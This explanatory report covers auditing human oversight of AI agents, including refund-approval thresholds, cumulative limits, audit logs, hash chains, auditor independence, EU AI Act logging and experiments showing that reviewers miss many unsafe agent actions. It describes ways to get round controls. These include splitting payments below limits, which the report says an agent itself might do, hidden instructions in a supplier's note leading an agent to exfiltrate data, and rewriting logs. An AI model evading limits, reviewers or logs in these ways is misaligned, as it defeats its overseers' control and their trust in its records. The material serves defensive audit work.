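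Training can make an agent's confidence scores useful as an early warning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this by rewarding an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome. But the agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at the same task would fail. A refund agent trained this way might mark foreign-currency refunds as difficult and still not notice the one it got wrong.

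The score also has to cover the whole decision. A refund may depend on five facts, such as the customer, the order and the amount. If the agent is 99% likely to read each one correctly, and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only about 95% of the time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore requires firms to measure calibration at the level at which they use the score, which in this example is the whole refund decision.

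### A threshold based on costs

A firm can derive a money threshold from four quantities: the cost of one review (*c*), the probability that the action is wrong (*p*), the share of errors that reviewers catch (*d*) and the loss if an error goes through (*L*). On average, a review prevents a loss of *p × d × L*, so it pays when

*p × d × L > c*

The threshold is the loss at which the two sides are equal:

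*L = c / (p × d)*

If a wrong refund loses its full amount, *L* is the size of the refund. The new example figures below replace the earlier ones for the two firms.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review, *c* | 4 euros | 4 euros |
| Probability of error, *p* | 1% | 0.2% |
| Share of errors caught, *d* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Threshold, *c / (p × d)* | 500 euros | 5,000 euros |

At Firm A, reviewing a 500-euro refund prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × 500 = 4 euros, which is what the review costs. At Firm B, the same review would prevent an average loss of 40 cents.

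This is a version of the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) cites work on that model going back to 1977. The basic model assumes that a review catches every error. Lonkar allows for errors that review misses and reaches a condition equivalent to the one above.

Both firms' thresholds can therefore be reasonable, although one is ten times the other. Firm B's agent makes a fifth as many errors, which is a good reason for a higher threshold. The remaining factor of two comes from Firm B's reviewers, who catch half as large a share of errors as Firm A's do. If they caught the same share, Firm B's threshold would be 2,500 euros.

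The arithmetic is correct, but it perversely justifies less review when reviewers are weaker, so a firm that neglects its reviewers can adopt a laxer rule. An auditor could instead calculate the threshold from the share of errors a competent reviewer would catch. Firm B would then have to review refunds above 2,500 euros. Until its reviewers improved, each review at that amount would cost 4 euros but save only 2, which would give the firm a reason to train them.

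Understaffing has a similar effect. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose reviews compete with other work. When the queue grows, each review delays more tasks, so it becomes rational to check only the riskier outputs. In the formula, these delays raise *c*, the cost of a review. If they double it to 8 euros, Firm A's threshold rises to 1,000 euros, even though the agent is no safer.

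The threshold also rises if the firm counts only its own share of the loss. Suppose Firm A's agent wrongly refuses refunds as often as it wrongly pays them, and reviewers catch both errors equally well. The customer bears the loss from a wrong refusal, and the firm estimates that it loses a tenth of the amount in future sales. If the firm counts the customer's loss, a person should approve refusals above 500 euros. If it counts only its own, the threshold is 5,000 euros. Firm B has the same threshold for refunds, but Firm A's reason for it is much worse.

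An auditor can ask for evidence of each input. Wages and the times on approval records give an estimate of *c*. A careful check of randomly chosen refunds, including ones nobody reviewed, gives the error rate *p*, and tests with known errors give *d*. The estimate of *p* is often the weakest of the three. If Firm B finds one error in a sample of 500 refunds, its best estimate is 0.2%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%. With *d* at 0.4, the lowest rate in that range gives a threshold of nearly 200,000 euros and the highest gives about 900 euros. The sample is therefore consistent with Firm B's threshold of 5,000 euros but is weak evidence for it.

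The error rate given to an AI reviewer can determine whether it checks anything. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI reviewers checked AI drafts under instructions that counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as 600 minutes, so checking saved time on average only when the error rate was above 4.5%. Nearly every reviewer checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that rate. A firm that gives such a reviewer too low an error rate may therefore get no checking.

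With calibrated confidence scores, a firm can use a separate *p* for each action. At Firm A's values for *c* and *d*, a 100-euro refund needs approval if the agent's confidence is below 95%, and a 1,000-euro refund if it is below 99.5%, so no single confidence threshold suits both. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies the same idea in its formal definition of what an agent may do alone, where the required probability never falls as the action becomes more severe.

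### Where the formula fails

The formula treats a rare disaster like a frequent nuisance if their average losses are equal. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the customer database each time it runs a certain command. The loss would be 5 million euros, and a reviewer would catch 80% of such errors. Review then saves 4 euros on average, the same as it costs, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either choice. But a firm that the loss would bankrupt has a strong reason to require review. It also couldn't have tested the command often enough to know that the probability is one in a million rather than one in ten thousand. Always requiring approval for this type of action avoids both problems.

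Rights don't fit the formula either. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions protect job applicants equally, whatever the job pays. An employer can't avoid them by showing that reviewing rejections costs more than the lost wages.

The formula also assesses each action separately, although an agent may build on its own mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this compounding by making the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. When the basic harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, the recommended share of actions to review is zero under the simple formula but about 20% under this model. When the harm is 80% of the cost, the share under this model is about 92%. These results depend on how fast errors spread, which few deployers will know.

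Finally, *d* can change with the threshold, because a lower threshold gives reviewers more work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the review of 125 coding actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes until they reach a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 actions, sending the reviewer 72% of all actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 39% through. Because the simulation assumes this rate of fatigue, it can't show how quickly real people tire, but it does show that a firm should measure *d* again after lowering its threshold. A cap on each reviewer's workload, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends, would keep a new threshold from overloading reviewers.

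### Split payments and cumulative limits

People can get around a limit on single refunds by splitting them. A fraudster who wants 4,990 euros from Firm A can request ten refunds of 499. The agent could also split a payment itself if it is told to finish quickly and large refunds keep stalling. Cumulative limits, such as the 30-day total for each customer described earlier, address this by counting earlier payments as well as the current one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

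The effect of a limit depends on which payments the firm adds together. If a fraudster opens 20 customer accounts and asks for 499 euros through each, no account reaches the limit per customer, and the firm loses 9,980 euros. If all the money goes to one bank account, a limit per recipient catches the second payment. Only a limit on the agent's total would stop the 1,000 mistaken payments of 40 euros in the earlier example. Suppose the agent normally pays out 8,000 euros a day in refunds without approval, and Firm A requires approval for any further refunds once the day's unapproved refunds reach 15,000. If the mistaken payments all fall on one day, the agent stops well before it has paid out the full 40,000.

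Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that IMDA profiles, uses a total of this kind for payroll. Before each monthly run, its human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. With salaries of 200,000 euros and a margin of 5%, the ceiling would be 210,000 euros. The hardware would block the transfer if an agent typed 40,000 instead of 4,000 for one employee, but not if it overpaid someone by 3,000, so the company would still need to check individual payments.

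The rule has to define the period too. With a limit per calendar month, a customer can receive 500 euros on 31 May and another 500 on 1 June without approval. A rolling 30-day total prevents this. The rule should also specify whether an approval resets the total to zero. If it does, the customer can receive another 500 euros without approval. If it doesn't, even a 5-euro refund needs approval until earlier payments drop out of the 30 days. Either choice is workable, but if the firm hasn't made one, two auditors will count different breaches.

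An auditor can look for splitting by counting payments just below and just above the limit. If Firm A's agent paid 60 refunds between 490 and 500 euros in a month and only five between 500 and 510, the auditor should examine the 60. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a popular product that costs 495 euros.

### Raising a threshold as an agent proves reliable

Deployers often plan to relax approval requirements once an agent has a good record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which a person approves every workflow that an agent submits. Before letting the agent perform a class of actions alone, the system's developers would need evidence that it can do so reliably without correction. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, has a vaguer plan. Its employees screen outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives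 them, and it expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer. An auditor can't test that plan unless it sets a required error rate.

A better record lowers *p* in the cost formula. If Firm A could show that its agent's error rate was 0.2% instead of 1%, its threshold would rise from 500 to 2,500 euros. How many error-free refunds would it take to show that?

If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the probability of *n* actions without an error is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one at which this probability is 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

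| Actions without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten clean approvals therefore prove very little, as Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*. They work for Pheo, whose control software uses ten as its default threshold, and they acknowledge that this is too few. However, the software resets the count after a rejection, and it always requires approval for 13 of its 33 types of action.

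Firm A needs about 1,500 refunds without an error to support a claim that its agent's error rate is below 0.2%. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 5% chance of passing this test, while one with a rate of 0.02% has a 74% chance. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) also finds that a rule is easier to certify when its error rate is well below what the organisation will tolerate. Firm A could instead plan to allow one error, but it would then need about 2,400 refunds. It has to choose the plan before it starts counting, because otherwise it could keep adding refunds until the results happened to support its claim.

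Only cases that the new rule would release count as evidence. Thousands of correct 20-euro refunds are weak evidence about refunds between 500 and 2,500 euros. If Firm A handles 300 of those larger refunds a month, it needs five months of perfect results to reach 1,500. Firm B handles 50 deletions a month, so it would need two and a half years. The refunds also need to be varied. If all 1,500 concern the same product and returns policy, they resemble one test repeated many times, and the 3/*n* bound makes the agent look safer than it is.

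Someone also has to notice the errors. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes measuring how often people correct an agent over fixed batches of its work, and requires a person to authorise each increase in autonomy. This is much clearer than waiting for the agent to "prove itself". But if Firm B's reviewers catch only 40% of errors, 1,500 refunds without a correction are consistent with an error rate as high as 0.5%, not 0.2%, so poor reviewing makes an agent look ready for more autonomy sooner. A separate, more careful check of the outcomes avoids this, and *The Digital Apprentice* adds a quality score where a validated one exists.

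Even a well-supported bound on the error rate doesn't limit the total number of errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, an agent that pays 4,000 refunds a day makes eight mistakes a day on average. A firm that raises its threshold therefore still needs cumulative limits. It also needs to keep checking a random sample, though a small sample is likely to catch only a sharp rise in errors. If Firm A checks 15 of the newly released refunds a month, it has a 79% chance of seeing at least one error in a month when the error rate jumps to 10%, but only a 14% chance if the rate rises from 0.2% to 1%.

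After a model update, the 1,500 refunds no longer count as evidence, because they tested the old agent. The new model may be better on average and still misread an invoice format that the old one handled correctly. Lonkar would require the agent to qualify again after a change to the model, the prompt or the threshold, since each can change the result. IMDA similarly suggests that a model update may need a full governance review.

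Firm A may not have to wait another five months. It can run the new version on the 1,500 stored requests, without letting it pay anyone, and compare its decisions with the known answers. It can keep using the old version until the new one passes. Testing on stored requests works less well when the agent has to hold a conversation, because a customer might have answered the new version's questions differently. Firm A also needs the provider to keep the old version available and announce updates. If the provider changes the model without notice, Firm A may keep relying on the record of an agent it no longer uses.

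## Records, and how far an auditor can trust them

The deployer's own records supply the figures behind a threshold and most of the evidence that the deployer followed it. Suppose a customer complains to Firm A in November that it refunded only 192 of the 320 euros she asked for in March. An auditor needs to know what the rule was in March, what the agent tried to do, who decided and what that person could see. Nobody is likely to remember eight months later, but Firm A can answer if it keeps a rule register, an action log, approval records and a change history.

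### The four records

The rule register lists every kind of action the agent can take, the oversight mode for each, and the reasons for that mode. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the provider's foundational task as making an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An auditor can use the same inventory to find gaps in a deployer's register. For example, if Firm A's agent has 14 tools and the register covers 12, two tools have no rule.

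Firm A's entry for refunds might look like this.

| Field | Firm A's entry |
|---|---|
| Action class | Pay a refund, in money or vouchers |
| Stakes | The firm loses the full amount if the refund is wrong |
| Reversibility | Irreversible: staff may take 14 days to notice an error, and a fraudster can move the money within an hour |
| Threshold | The refund would bring the customer's 30-day total above 500 euros, or the day's unapproved refunds have reached 15,000 euros |
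| Oversight mode | Approval above the threshold, review afterwards below it |
| Reasons | A review costs 4 euros, 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, so the threshold is 4 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 500 euros |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Version | 3, in force since 1 March 2026 |
| Exceptions | Recalled products: the safety manager may approve a whole list of refunds at once, until 30 June 2026 |

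The action log has one entry for each tool call, including calls that software blocked. It also needs an entry each time the agent refuses a customer, since a refusal may involve no tool call. Each entry records the time, the agent's version, the tool and its inputs, the rule's version, the oversight mode and the result.

The entry should also identify whoever asked for the action. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that carries out the action may all be different. If an entry says only that the refund agent paid 320 euros, an auditor cannot tell whether a customer asked for the money or the agent followed an instruction in a supplier's email. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace each consequential action to a person, check that it stayed within what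 that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably offer all three.

The approval record covers the reviewer's part. This one belongs to the customer who complained.

| Field | Approval record |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund of 320 euros for five broken lamps, 12 March 2026 |
| Why it needed approval | Rule version 3: after an earlier refund of 260 euros, the 30-day total would be 580 euros |
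| What the reviewer saw | Saved copies of the order, the customer's message and photo, the earlier refund and the agent's reasons |
| Reviewer | Employee 417, who may approve refunds up to 2,000 euros |
| Decision | Changed to 192 euros |
| Reviewer's reason | The photo shows three broken lamps, at 64 euros each |
| Time | Shown at 10:42:05, decided at 10:44:20 |
| Result | The agent paid 192 euros at 10:44:31 (log entry 88,214) |

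The record has to hold copies of what the reviewer saw, because a link to the customer's file would show an auditor the file as it is in November. If the customer sent a second photo on 15 March, after the review, showing all five lamps broken, the reviewer would appear to have ignored it. The two times show how fast the reviewer decided, which can help an auditor judge the review's quality.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends much the same content. A review request should include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the task's history, and the log should record who decided, when and why. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It would instead accept a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the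 trigger for stepping in, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

The change history records each change to the rule, the model, the agent's instructions, its tools and its permissions, along with who made it and why. Suppose Firm A's limit was 1,000 euros until the end of February, and that month the agent paid 40 refunds between 500 and 1,000 euros without approval. An auditor who applied the current register to February's log would wrongly report 40 breaches.

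People disagree about which of these records matters most. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that deployers of agents must be able to show oversight of each consequential action, with a recorded decision and reason. He develops an open-source tool that produces such records. Remy Wehrung replied that the earlier question is why a firm gave an agent permission to read, export and delete data, which cannot be learned from a log of actions. Sirkkavaara responded that without a log, there is only the firm's own word for its justification. Both are right, and an auditor needs the reasons in the register to answer Wehrung's question and the log to check whether those reasons still fit what the agent does.

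### What the AI Act and the standards require

The AI Act requires much less than this, and only for high-risk systems, so it gives Firm A no logging duties. That would change if Firm A used its customer-service agent in credit or insurance decisions, as Nannini and colleagues point out.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the Act prescribes no format. The Act requires logs to name reviewers only for remote biometric identification. A recruitment agent's log could record that the agent rejected application 311 at 14:02, omit whether a recruiter looked at it, and arguably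 still satisfy Article 12.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such a log is not good enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many serious failures in such work come from confusion about who is responsible or from how people use their power to intervene, and a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls shows neither. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between people and the system. This is an argument about what Article 12 ought to mean, and the Commission has not adopted it.

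Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls. Six months can be too short. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in January, and in September she learns that the agent misread her degree certificate. If the employer kept the log for only six months, it deleted the evidence in July.

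CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), would require logs of irreversible harm to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The time it takes to notice an error would then determine how long a firm keeps its logs, as well as whether it can undo the action. The draft also describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs whether the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This checks the product against the provider's design, so a log could pass without showing whether the deployer followed its own approval rule.

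The Act's closest equivalent to a rule register is the description of human oversight in the Article 27 rights assessment. A city council that uses a recruitment agent must write this assessment, but a supermarket that uses the same agent does not have to. The council submits its answers to the authority on a template from the EU's AI Office. The Act doesn't require thresholds, reasons or an owner, so "trained recruiters review rejections" might be enough. The council must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed, but Article 27 doesn't require it to keep the old version.

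Technical standards may fill in some of the detail, though most are unfinished.

| Standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems | Published in 2023; a European standard since 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | 2026 edition; European version in final draft |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft |
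| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft, out for consultation since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Draft, out for comment since July 2026 |

The European drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight used to be one document, but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists them as separate parts. BSI, Britain's standards body, released the human oversight part for comment as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, Germany's standards institute, gives the status of ISO/IEC 24970 on its project page *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, and still lists ISO/IEC 42105 as a draft.

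Of the five, only ISO/IEC 42001 is finished in both its international and European forms. Slovenia's standards institute published its edition in May 2026, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It concerns how a firm runs its AI work as a whole, so a certificate is evidence that Firm A has a process for setting and revising its rules, but gives little indication of whether 500 euros is a sensible limit or whether anyone approved a particular refund.

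According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause summary of the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a system should make log entries during normal operation, during automated monitoring and when a person intervenes. The draft sets no fixed layout for these entries, so one firm could log "refund, 320 euros, changed to 192 by employee 417" and another "operator intervention, 10:44". An auditor could then compare the firms' approval rates but not their decisions.

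### The written rule and the enforced rule

Software often determines whether oversight happens as the register describes. Many deployers send every tool call through a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. When Firm A's agent requests a refund, the gateway reads the amount, the customer and the history, and applies a coded version of the rule. It then lets the call through, holds it for a reviewer or blocks it, and writes a log entry.

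AWS recommends sorting actions into three tiers and enforcing a rule for each. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions go ahead but the operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Enforcing these rules in software creates a second version of them, which can differ from the version in the register.

An auditor can look for differences by sending test requests through a copy of the gateway. Suppose Firm A's auditor does this on 1 July, with a test customer who has no earlier refunds.

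| Test request | Register | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 500 euros | Pay | Pay |
| 500.01 euros | Approval | Approval |
| 450 pounds (about 520 euros) | Approval | Pay |
| 600 euros for a recalled kettle, on the safety manager's June list | Approval | Pay |

The gateway ignores the currency and still applies an exception that ended the day before. Either error could remain for years if the auditor read only the register. The auditor should test the rules the gateway has actually loaded, not just the file engineers wrote them in. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules for AI systems that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, so its name and version were misleading about which rules were running.

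The auditor next applies the written rule to real actions, using a short script that reads July's log and works out which refunds needed approval. If the script finds 420 and Firm A has 411 approval records, the auditor has nine cases to investigate. This check shows how often a mismatch affected real refunds, while test requests can also reveal a mismatch that hasn't yet affected a customer.

Both checks assume the log is complete. The auditor can test this against a record that Firm A doesn't produce, such as a statement from its payment company. If the log contains 4,000 refunds and the statement contains 4,012, 12 never went through the gateway. Employees may have paid those by hand, in which case the agent's rule doesn't cover them, but Firm A should be able to show who paid each one.

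Differences also arise when reviewers don't respond. AWS advises firms to set a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe default applies. If the register lists "approval" but the gateway pays after 24 hours without an answer, refunds will go out unapproved whenever the team is short of staff. The register should include the default, and the log should distinguish approved refunds from those paid because the request timed out.

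### Whether anyone could have altered the records

An auditor who reads a log months after it was written has to consider whether anyone has changed it. Help Net Security points out that an auditor cannot rule this out with ordinary application logs, because an administrator can edit them like any other file.

The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software computes from data, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes "192 euros" to "320 euros" in entry 88,214, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 88,215, and anyone who checks the chain will see the mismatch.

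Sirkkavaara describes a hash chain as a simple way to make tampering evident without a trusted third party. Ghanem and Al-Bander require an outside witness to hold hashes of the log. Their position is more convincing, since whoever controls the log could alter an entry and rebuild the chain from that point onwards. If Firm A sends the latest hash to its auditor every evening, a rebuilt chain won't match the hashes the auditor already has.

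Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The AI Act requires automatic logs under Article 12, but it doesn't require that they be protected against later changes.

### Three grades of independence

The integrity of the evidence is one of Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scales of independence, each of which runs from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | AI components shared with the agent | What protects the evidence |
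|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Nothing: it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The provider keeps the log, so the agent cannot edit it |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the deployer pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signatures and an outside witness reveal later changes |
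| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data | Secure hardware also makes it hard to fabricate records in the first place |

Auditors increasingly use AI agents themselves, and two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If Firm A's agent misreads a certain invoice layout, an auditor's agent from the same model family will probably misread it too, and its agreement will look like confirmation. A person who checks the invoice by hand uses neither the model nor the agent's software. A simple script doesn't use the model either, but if it reads invoices through the same software connection as the agent, and that connection drops the last page, both will miss the items on that page.

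The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because an honest outside auditor can't reach a sound opinion from a falsified log, and if the auditor's employer can suppress the findings, even a perfect log is of little use. Averaging the grades would hide such weaknesses. For example, a regulator's auditor who used the deployer's own model and relied on the agent's own account would score 3, 0 and 0, which averages 1, but the overall grade is 0.

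Suppose Firm A's internal audit team rechecks refunds with a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. The audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a team auditing this way would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They start with 100 faults that the first agent missed and assume that 90% have a cause that affects both agents, so the second agent misses those 90 too. It catches 9.9 of the other ten on average. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which leaves 5.9.

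Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this result from a mathematical model using inputs they chose, and did not test any real agent or audit team. When they vary the shared portion from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result counts only what the second agent contributes, so a team whose members check refunds themselves could do much better. They propose replacing the assumptions with measurements by placing known faults in test agents and counting how many each kind of auditor finds.

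For faults that ordinary logs cannot reveal, this audit finds nothing if an operator rewrites the log, however diligent the team. This conclusion depends less on the exact inputs than others do. The model also suggests that hiring an outside firm may help less than changing the tools. An outside firm that used the deployer's model family, with well-protected logs, would find and report 8.9% of the hardest type of fault. An internal team with AI models different from the deployer's, separate automatic checks and even better-protected logs would find and report 51.6%, or 30.6% if using different models reduces shared mistakes by less than assumed.

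The lowest-grade rule can also rank audits badly. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1 because it reports to the firm it audits. An audit that scores 2 on all three scales gets a higher grade, yet in the model it finds and reports only 45.8% of the hardest faults under the original assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the problem and want auditors to publish all three grades next to the overall grade. A regulator that required "grade 2 or above" would reject the internal team's audit, even though it performs better in the model.

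Existing rules mostly concern the first scale. ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the bodies that certify firms under ISO/IEC 42001, requires impartiality but does not address shared AI components or the integrity of logs. New York City's definition of an independent bias auditor does not address either issue.

### What a record covers

A record that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to include a statement of its scope, covering whether the process that produced it finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why.

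They took the idea from a test of their method by Certisyn, a company that sells verification services. Certisyn had recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses, some of them more than once, and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those, the record was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most Certisyn's software would read. A hash of such a record is valid but covers only the beginning of the page.

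The same could happen at Firm A. If it exports 12,000 refunds for a quarter with a tool that stops at 10,000 rows, the auditor receives a genuine file with a sixth of the refunds missing. A declaration of its scope would read:

- **Finished:** no, the export stopped at 10,000 rows
- **Population:** all refunds from 1 July to 30 September
- **Left out:** the 2,000 most recent refunds, because of the row limit

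An auditor who receives no such declaration should draw conclusions only about the 10,000 refunds in the file. Firm A could not use the file to show that it followed its rule in late September.

### Logs held by a provider, and confidential logs

When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the deployer may have only some of the records. It might hold the approvals while the provider holds the tool calls and the model version. If the deployer of a high-risk system keeps approval records for two years but the provider deletes its logs after six months, then for the remaining 18 months an auditor could see that a person approved an action but not what the agent did next.

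A deployer can prevent this with a contract that sets one retention period for both companies, gives the deployer's auditor access, and requires the provider to report any change of model. The deployer can also keep its own copy of each tool call as it passes through the gateway. The auditor can then compare the two logs, and a change to only one would show up as a difference.

The logs may also be confidential, since they can contain customers' addresses, employees' names and details of how a firm detects fraud. According to VDE's summary, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lets outsiders see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. Ghanem and Al-Bander recognise that better evidence means keeping more data for longer, and suggest applying the strongest protection only to the records an auditor's opinion depends on. For Firm A, those would be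 the records of refunds, deletions and approvals, but not every conversation about delivery times.

Removing names can solve part of the problem, but careless redaction makes a rule impossible to check. Firm A's threshold depends on each customer's total over 30 days. If the firm deletes the names, or gives every refund a new random code, the auditor cannot add up one customer's refunds. Firm A should replace each customer's name with its own code, used throughout the file, and keep the key that links codes to names. The auditor can then ask to see the full records of, say, 60 refunds at Firm A's office. The auditor should choose those 60 from the payment company's statement so that Firm A cannot control the selection.

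## Whether human review works

An auditor can see from a log that an employee spent two minutes on a refund before approving it, but not whether the employee would have noticed a wrong refund. The cost formula for thresholds depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. The assumed rates in the examples were 80% at Firm A and 40% at Firm B, but recent experiments suggest that many real rates are lower.

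### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, as when a recruiter reads an agent's ranking carefully but assumes it is better than her own judgment. Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. A clerk with approval fatigue might approve the 60th refund of the morning without opening the order. Fewer requests would help the clerk but not the recruiter. She might do better if she had to record her own ranking before seeing the agent's, which is one of the remedies proposed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

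Both problems are older than AI agents. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice the more a system does by itself, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Green's 2022 critique of human oversight policies for a more basic doubt, that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible.

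Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act. Their evidence that reviewers' skills suffer lasting harm is fairly thin, since some of it comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing. Researchers have much better evidence of lapses within a single session.

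### What experiments have found

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, allowing or denying each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants allowed 40% of these. Some of those approvals may have been deliberate, because a user might be happy for an assistant to buy $12 travel insurance unasked.

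Another 35 participants first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Setting their own rules evidently didn't make them stricter when the agent asked, although Yan did not assign all of these participants at random.

Other errors are hard to see in the request itself. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the approval prompt showed.

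| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

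Two firms that both require approval can therefore get very different protection from it. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, and the version that stated it did no better than the log when an error depended on a chain of earlier steps.

Reviewers often don't know that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 faults of this kind. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people tried a new display of an agent's work. With it, they found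 errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong.

The largest experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), produced the worst result. 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

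| Experiment | Bad items each person saw | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent faults | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible faults | 39% |
| Anthropic | 1 prompt in a session | 14% |

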